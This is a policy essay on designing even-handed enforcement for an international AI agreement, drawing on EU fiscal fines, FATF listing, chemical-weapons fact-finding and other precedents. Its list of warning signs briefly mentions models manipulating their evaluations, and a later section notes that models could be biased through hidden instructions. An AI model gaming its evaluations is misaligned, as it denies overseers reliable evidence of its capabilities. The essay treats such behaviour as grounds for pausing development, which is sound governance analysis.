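In 2011 the EU made it harder for ministers to block fines on euro members. Previously, a qualified majority of ministers had to approve a fine. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), a fine of 0.2 percent of GDP takes effect unless a qualified majority rejects it within ten days. If there were 20 equal votes and a qualified majority were 14, seven ministers could have stopped a fine under the old system by withholding support, while 14 would have to oppose it under the new one.

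The reversal covered the fine but not the finding before it, and it allowed a waiver. In July 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. According to the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016), this finding legally obliged the Commission to propose fines. The Commission then used an option in the rules to recommend cancelling them, and the ministers agreed.

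The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) gives the reasons for cancelling Portugal's fine of about €359 million. The ministers found no exceptional economic circumstances that would justify a reduction, and they rejected Portugal's argument that a fine would prevent it from correcting the deficit. They cancelled the fine anyway, citing earlier spending cuts and reforms, and promises of more. The reversed vote made no difference, because the Commission and the ministers both wanted to be lenient.

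France's case did not reach that stage. When asked in 2016 why France kept receiving exceptions, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker replied, "Because it is France." DW's *Dijsselbloem accuses Juncker of fiscal laxness* reports that Jeroen Dijsselbloem, who chaired the meetings of euro finance ministers, criticised this as damaging to the rules' credibility. A reversed vote cannot help if the body that starts the process never sends ministers a proposal.

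By June 2026 the EU had never fined a country for an excessive deficit, according to The Jakarta Post's *EU eases spending rules to tackle energy shock* (2026), although reformed rules had been in force since 2024. The Sofia Globe's *Dombrovskis* (2026) reports that the Commission recommended a fine for Bulgaria on 24 November. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega puts the proposed amount at 0.02 percent of GDP, or about €25 million, a tenth of the rate in the 2011 regulation.

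The Commission took no further steps against France or Belgium that day. It estimated their 2026 deficits at 5.5 and 5.2 percent of GDP, according to Demokraatti's *Komissio kovistelee Ranskaa Belgiaa velasta ja alijäämistä* (2026). Bulgaria's projected deficit was 4.1 percent, according to The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (June 2026). Germany also avoided a procedure, through an exemption, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

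The rules no longer depend on the deficit alone, so these figures do not establish that the stronger country was spared, even though they appear to show it. Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries* explains that the Commission mainly checks whether a government keeps to an agreed path for spending growth. In June it judged that France was still keeping to its path closely enough, though it saw a risk that spending would grow by 1.4 percent instead of the agreed 1.2 percent. Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, called the proposed fine unfair but described the reasons for it as procedural, not political, in The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC's proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026).

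B.T.'s *Frankrig og Belgien undgår igen EU-krav trods store underskud og gæld* (2026) reports that, in treating France and Belgium leniently, the Commission took account of defence spending and of the fact that neither country had yet adopted a budget for the following year. The second reason is harder to defend. A government hardly deserves more time because its parliament is deadlocked over the budget that is supposed to reduce the deficit.

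### Rewriting the criteria for the poorest countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has changed its rules to rely less on political discretion. Experts from other countries review each state's laws and how well they work. Poor enough ratings can lead to further examination and a place on the "grey list", which makes banks more cautious about dealing with the country. The criteria are public and mostly numerical, so they leave less room for favouritism than a free choice of targets would.

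They also produced many listings of poor countries whose banks matter little to world finance. In October 2024 the FATF changed which countries with poor ratings it would examine first. According to FATF (2024), it now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. Countries on the UN's list of least developed countries are exempt unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and even then they can get two years to improve before a listing. The FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists.

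The FATF, too, rewrote its rule after seeing which countries it hit. Unlike the EU's decision on France and Germany in 2003, however, the change applied only to the next round of reviews and rested on a principle that any country could check, so it would pass Franck's test of coherence. Some discretion remains in deciding what counts as a significant risk. *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), from the London think tank RUSI, quotes RUSI's Tom Keatinge, who wanted the FATF to go further and hold the large financial centres that handle illicit money to higher standards. An AI agreement might similarly spare countries with very little computing power and still be too lenient with those that have the most.

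### Why governments want to keep some discretion

Automatic penalties can punish innocent states. Suppose monitors screen 1,000 large computing jobs a year, ten of which are forbidden training runs. Their software catches all ten but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50. If every flag brought a penalty, about five out of six penalties would be mistaken. Using flags to trigger inspections would be safer, with a penalty only if inspectors confirmed the violation or the state kept them out.

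An automatic trigger also makes it hard to respond to new facts. During the 30 days, Iran reached an agreement with the IAEA on renewed cooperation. Algeria, Pakistan and others wanted time to see whether it would work, but the Council could allow this only by passing a resolution. The procedure treated a state that had begun to cooperate the same as one that had not, although Iran might have been stalling, and the Europeans could point to years of earlier delay.

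Penalties can also wreck a negotiation. Iranian officials warned that restored sanctions could lead Iran to leave the NPT, which would have ended inspectors' remaining legal access. A country cannot undo a nuclear test, so under the original Glenn Amendment nothing India or Pakistan did after testing could have ended the sanctions. Clinton could offer them relief only after Congress gave him the power to waive the sanctions.

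These are good reasons to allow waivers, but not to make them easy or permanent. The 1998 law made Clinton's first waivers expire after a year. A treaty could also require each waiver to win the same large majority that the EU requires to reject a fine, and to come with published reasons that the next violator can cite. Portugal's case shows that requiring reasons is a weak safeguard on its own, because ministers can find something to praise in almost any case.

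### Events that could trigger a response under an AI agreement

A good trigger is easy to observe, hard to redefine and closely related to the danger. The three most obvious candidates for AI differ in these respects:

| Event | Evidence | Likely dispute | Effect of technical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered computing cluster | Chip sales, electricity use, heat | Whether several buildings form one cluster | Better chips make a limit on their number too loose |
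| Training run over a compute threshold | Meters, cloud records, developers' logs | Whether two linked runs count as one | Better algorithms make the threshold too loose |
| Refused inspection | A valid request and a missed deadline | Whether a delay over visas or safety is a refusal | Very little |

Of the possible triggers, a refused inspection is the most like a nuclear test, because other governments can establish that it happened without measuring anything. It would also stay relevant as the technology changed. But its fairness depends on which sites inspectors may visit and how often they ask. If the leading states could exclude military data centres, they could keep inspectors out without formally refusing an inspection. They would also have few occasions to refuse if the agency rarely asked to visit.

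A fixed compute threshold would quickly become too high. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the threshold would be 36 times too high by the time negotiators had spent two years agreeing on an amendment. They could instead write a schedule into the treaty that lowered the threshold sixfold every year. But after three years, the threshold would be eight times too low if efficiency had only tripled each year, and almost five times too high if efficiency had risen tenfold each year. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which a limit on training would not cover.

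A board would therefore have to keep revising the threshold. One protection against favouritism is to apply each revision only to training runs that begin after it. The board could then correct mistakes in the rule but not excuse past violations.

### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes triggers that depend less on a single number. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who formerly chaired the FATF's risk group, argues that the United States and China need not agree on values or on a permanent speed limit, because neither benefits from losing control of an AI system. Wagman says they should instead agree in advance on early warning signs and on which development steps would slow or pause when those signs appeared.

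The suggested signs include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development practices that make it harder for people to see what the systems are doing.

The brakes would apply before a model reached the dangerous capability. Wagman accepts that verification can never be perfect, and wants cheating to be detectable and to have serious enough consequences that complying makes strategic sense.

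These signs would stay useful longer than a threshold of 10²⁴ operations because they are closer to the danger, but they would also be much easier to dispute. An inspector can count operations, while two governments could look at the same model and disagree about whether its progress was "sharp". Governments would also have to judge whether capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards, since the brake is supposed to apply then too. The proposal thus reduces the need to rewrite the rule but gives governments more discretion over whether it has been triggered, so independent fact-finding would matter more than under a simple compute limit.

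A pause triggered by a warning sign would be easier to accept than a punishment, since a developer could trigger it without breaking any rule. It might also treat the two leading countries more evenly if a warning sign in either one slowed both. But each government would then have a reason to exaggerate warning signs in the other country whenever its own companies were behind.

### Who would carry out the penalty

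Even when everyone accepts a trigger, somebody has to apply the penalty. Suspending chip sales would hurt Brazil within months but do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

Under the EU's 2011 regulation, the Council can require a government to deposit 0.2 percent of its GDP with the Commission before any fine, and the deposit becomes the fine if the government still fails to act. Members of an AI agreement could likewise place money with a neutral institution when they joined, so that nobody would have to collect a fine from an unwilling great power. However, any deposit that the United States or China would accept is probably small compared with what either country might hope to gain by breaking the limit.

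The more serious penalty for either would be that the other stopped complying. A treaty could provide that if one of them refused an inspection, the other could suspend its own limits after a fixed period, without a vote or an outside enforcer. But this would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent and harm every other member, so it makes sense only as a last step, after a pause and an attempt to settle the dispute.

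## Other designs for even-handed AI enforcement

A trigger determines only whether a known event leads to a penalty. Favouritism can also occur when states write the duties, inspectors look for violations, or a board judges the evidence. Eight other designs address those stages, and other treaties have tried something similar to each.

### Duties that follow capability

Instead of naming countries, a treaty can place its duties on any country above a set level of computing power or capability. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that computing power can be measured by total operations or by processing speed. A limit on total operations applies to a training run, while a limit on speed applies to a data centre before anyone trains a model in it.

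*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes basing each country's AI duties on its development, technical capacity and institutions, because developing countries otherwise carry heavy compliance costs without real influence. It takes UN climate policy as one model, and *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) cites the 1997 Kyoto Protocol as a major example. But Kyoto limited emissions only for a fixed list of industrialised countries, and China stayed off the list even after it became the largest emitter. The US Senate had voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without new commitments from developing countries, and the United States never ratified Kyoto.

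The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better precedent because it set a numerical threshold. A developing country got ten extra years to comply only if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person.

No AI treaty has set duties according to the capabilities of general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the Council of Europe's 2024 convention the only binding treaty on AI and finds that it sets no such duties. A numerical threshold would also need frequent revision, because of both steady progress and sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2.

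### Rivals as each other's inspectors

Brazil and Argentina set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors inspect the other's sites. Each country names two of the four members of the governing commission and supplies six of the 12 members of the secretariat. The secretariat's top two officials swap posts every year.

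According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), inspectors spent 156 working days at Argentina's 50 facilities, or about three days per facility, and 387 at Brazil's 25, or about 15 per facility. The report explains that one Brazilian power plant was moving used fuel into storage, which required inspectors to be there almost continuously for months. Inspection effort therefore differed greatly despite equal rights to inspect, for a reason that both governments could check.

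The arrangement depends on each government wanting to catch the other's violations. The commission reports anomalies to the two governments, according to a United Nations document, so they could agree to ignore one. Outsiders get independent assurance from the IAEA, which inspects alongside ABACC. ABACC has no public record of handling a serious violation. Its inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, which gives them expertise, but the equivalent for AI would send an American company's engineers into a Chinese competitor's data centre.

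An AI version would let American and Chinese inspectors visit each other's data centres, with a third group watching for collusion. Scher and colleagues' draft includes only part of this. It suggests that the United States and China could place auditors in high-risk research organisations and interview researchers, but it doesn't offer other members the same access to American or Chinese organisations.

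### Fact-finding apart from punishment

Technical staff can establish what happened and publish their findings, leaving a political body to decide on penalties. The best precedent comes from Syria. In 2015 the Security Council set up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons there. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, and the following month Russia vetoed the team's renewal. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of whom has a veto under the treaty, then voted 82 to 24 to let staff at the OPCW, the body that implements the treaty, identify perpetrators. Those investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

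Russia could therefore protect Syria from the Council's sanctions but not from a public finding. However, Syria was a small state with few allies, so this precedent doesn't show that investigators would get the same access in Russia or the United States.

AI investigators would often have ambiguous evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists steps that could come before a full accusation: ask for clarification, run a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary pause of a computing cluster, or impose partial penalties. To keep investigation separate from punishment, the technical staff should control only the investigative steps and leave the penalties to the board.

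The UN already has an expert body that could advise the enforcers of an AI agreement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. However, the panel has no right to enter data centres, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the arrangement as soft, meaning that it does not bind states.

### Voting rules that stop a protector

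Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) now adopt a ruling unless every member, including the winner, opposes it. The United States lost many cases under this rule and changed its policy after several of them. It later blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear new appeals. An AI treaty would need to protect appointments as well as votes on rulings, for instance by letting board members serve until their successors take over.

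A treaty can fairly easily bar an accused state from voting on its own case, but it is harder to exclude the states that protect it. When EU members consider whether one of them has seriously breached the union's basic values, the accused has no vote but all the others must agree. Hungary promised to block such a finding against Poland. Barring allies from voting would not solve this problem, because members would argue about which states count as allies.

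A simpler design would borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for challenge inspections, so that a technical finding would stand unless three-quarters of the board rejected it. The convention bars both the accuser and the accused from voting.

### Review for those penalised

In 2001 a Security Council committee froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, over alleged links to al-Qaeda, without showing him the evidence. The European Court of Justice annulled the EU's measure against him in 2008 because it allowed no hearing and no effective review. The next year, the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests from people who wanted to be removed from the sanctions list. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee votes to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Council. The committee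 removed Kadi in 2012.

The UN Ombudsperson covers only the sanctions list for Islamic State and al-Qaeda, so people under most other UN sanctions have no equivalent, and neither do states. An AI treaty could let both companies and governments seek review from people who can see secret evidence.

This kind of review corrects penalties that a board should not have imposed, but it does nothing about violators that escaped punishment, because they do not appeal. The treaty could therefore also let any member challenge a decision to close a case, and let the reviewers send the case back to the board for another vote.

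### Benefits tied to compliance

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has paid for developing countries to switch to safer chemicals since 1991. Rich and developing countries each hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee. A country that misses its targets usually gets help first, but the treaty's members can also suspend its rights under the treaty. Developing countries had almost entirely stopped using the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the 2010 deadline.

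The fund succeeded partly because substitutes were available and affordable. Nobody can offer a country a substitute for frontier AI, but a treaty could provide computing power for permitted uses. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) suggests phased access to computing power and four tests of fairness: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether countries build their own capacity. A scheme that rented out American chips might pass the test on benefits but fail those on voice and capacity.

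Tying benefits to compliance also carries a risk. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, treat benefit-sharing and collective security as separate functions and expect several institutions to handle them. If one treaty combined the two, a country's hospitals could lose their computing power because of a dispute over a secret training run. The threat of losing benefits would also work only on recipients, since a leading state gets nothing from the fund.

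### Privileges with an end date

The Chemical Weapons Convention let members that already had chemical weapons keep them temporarily, under inspection, while they destroyed them. Russia and the United States missed the final deadline of 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The nuclear-weapon states still have not disarmed under Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets no deadline and provides for no inspectors.

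A short-term privilege can also lapse because its holder loses the support needed to renew it. The Security Council's one-year protection of American peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court ended in 2004, when the United States lacked the votes to renew it again.

In an AI treaty, the leading states' special seats or their exemption for existing models could expire unless a large majority renewed them. The expiry date would have to be early, because a privilege that seemed modest at signature could give its holder a decisive lead before it ran out. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which compounds to a factor of 243 over five years.

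### Published enforcement rates

The Paris Memorandum on port inspections, an agreement among European countries and Canada, publishes how many ships flying each country's flag its members inspect and detain. It uses three years of results to sort flags into white, grey and black lists, and members inspect ships under badly performing flags more often. A shipowner who complains of bias can at least check the figures.

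An AI agency could publish findings and penalties by country in the same way. Readers would need help interpreting them, because some governments have no law that would let them stop a company. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that 78 percent of the AI frameworks it counted across policy areas in the Global South were non-binding. A high rate of violations in such countries might reflect weak law more than bad faith. With only a few cases a year, the agency should publish an account of each one as well as the percentages.

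### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents that obey instructions except when doing so would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, such an agent would find the relevant provisions, consider plausible readings, consult any rulings by the treaty's arbitral body and estimate the chance of a breach. It would refuse if the chance exceeded the level the treaty allowed. An agent handling export licences could refuse to ship chips to a suspended ally as readily as to a suspended rival.

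Legal skill may be less of an obstacle than trust. In a 2025 moot court competition, AI-written briefs received average to superior scores. But in tests by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described the method for establishing a rule of customary law and then did not use it.

Deciding who would control the agents' design is harder. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that the companies that build models shape their values and could bias them through later training or hidden instructions, and that a model built by a government would raise similar suspicions. States could publish the instructions, but each would still have to verify that the others were running the published version. Most small states would probably have to use American or Chinese models, so they would depend on a leading power to interpret a treaty that limits that power.

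AI agents could be biased even if nobody tampered with them. *Treaty-Following AI* says governments would be unlikely to deploy agents that ignored their own state's interests when choosing among defensible readings of a provision. Two states' agents could therefore follow the same treaty and reach different results. A shared arbitral body would narrow the differences if its members did not all come from the leading states. Parties could also test for favouritism by giving an agent the same facts twice with the countries' names swapped.

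Even a perfectly neutral agent binds only the government that uses it. A government that wanted to break the limit could give the work to people or to an agent without the restriction.

### What a leading state would sign

The United States and China might accept mutual inspection, as the United States and Russia did under New START. A leading state could also accept review, because it might need it itself, and a benefits fund, because the fund would be cheap compared with its AI spending. It would probably agree to publish enforcement rates if it could delay or remove sensitive details. It would accept duties based on capability only if its main rival was also capable enough to be bound by them, as the US Senate's vote before Kyoto suggests.

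A powerful government might accept independent fact-finding. If it were confident of its own compliance, it would gain from credible findings about its rival, but it would want to keep inspectors out of some military sites. It would probably refuse a voting rule that let others impose severe penalties on it, for the same reasons that the great powers insisted on a veto in the UN Security Council. It might accept an end date for its privileges if it expected to have them renewed or to be free to leave the agreement.

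Proposals to put verification into chips raise the same choice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes agreements that only verify compliance, leaving states to retaliate against violations, from agreements that build international rules into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that verification alone gives states no new power to coerce one another. If the rules were built in, changing them would require signatures from key states or a large majority, and even the strongest state could not easily quit. Small states would value this constraint, but it would give a leading state a reason to refuse built-in rules. A state that makes chips could still leave gradually by producing ordinary chips without the rules built in.

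### The same violation in two countries

Suppose a company in a leading power and a company in a small state each use 1,000 undeclared Nvidia H100 chips for five weeks. Each trains a model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Both countries belong to a treaty that includes all eight designs.

| Design | Leading power | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Duties by capability | In breach | In breach |
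| Mutual inspection | Many places to hide the chips | Few places to hide them |
| Separate fact-finding | Can plausibly say that it did not know | Can hardly say so |
| Voting rule | Allies cannot block the finding | The same |
| Review | Has its own experts and lawyers | Needs outside help |
| Shared benefits | Has nothing to lose | Loses shared computing power |
| Expiring privileges | Keeps some until the date | Never had any |
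| Published rates | The case appears | The case appears |

Inspection makes the largest difference. Scher and colleagues' draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any member's territory. If the leading power had 200 sites where the chips could be, and inspectors had no information about which to choose, they would have a 10 percent chance of finding the chips in a year. If the small state had four such sites, inspectors could visit all of them.

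Even a neutral investigator might then judge the two governments differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the problem of telling a company's violation from one its government backed, and suggests that host governments could reasonably be expected to detect and report violations. A government with millions of advanced chips in its country could overlook 1,000 of them, but the small state's government could hardly do so if the country had only 5,000 in total.

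The penalty would also differ in effect, since a ban on buying chips does little to a country whose own companies design them.

The earlier model of compliance shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the chance of detecting a violation is 0.1 for the leading power and 1 for the small state, and the penalty would do them harm of 10 and 30 respectively. Suppose also that the designs raise the chance that a detected violation by the leading power is punished from 0.2 to 0.9, which is already the chance for the small state. The leading power's expected penalty then rises from 0.2 to 0.9, while the small state's is 27. These numbers are invented, but the voting rule and independent fact-finding mainly affect the chance of punishment and leave the chance of detection and the harm from the penalty almost unchanged.

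Setting the inspection quota in proportion to the number of sites would help more. With 100 visits a year, the leading power's expected penalty would be 4.5. A penalty that shut down the same share of each country's computing power would narrow the gap further, but inspectors could enforce it in the leading power only if its government let them in. If that government refused and left the treaty, it would still have its chips and its model. The small state could leave too, but it would then need to find someone willing to sell it chips.
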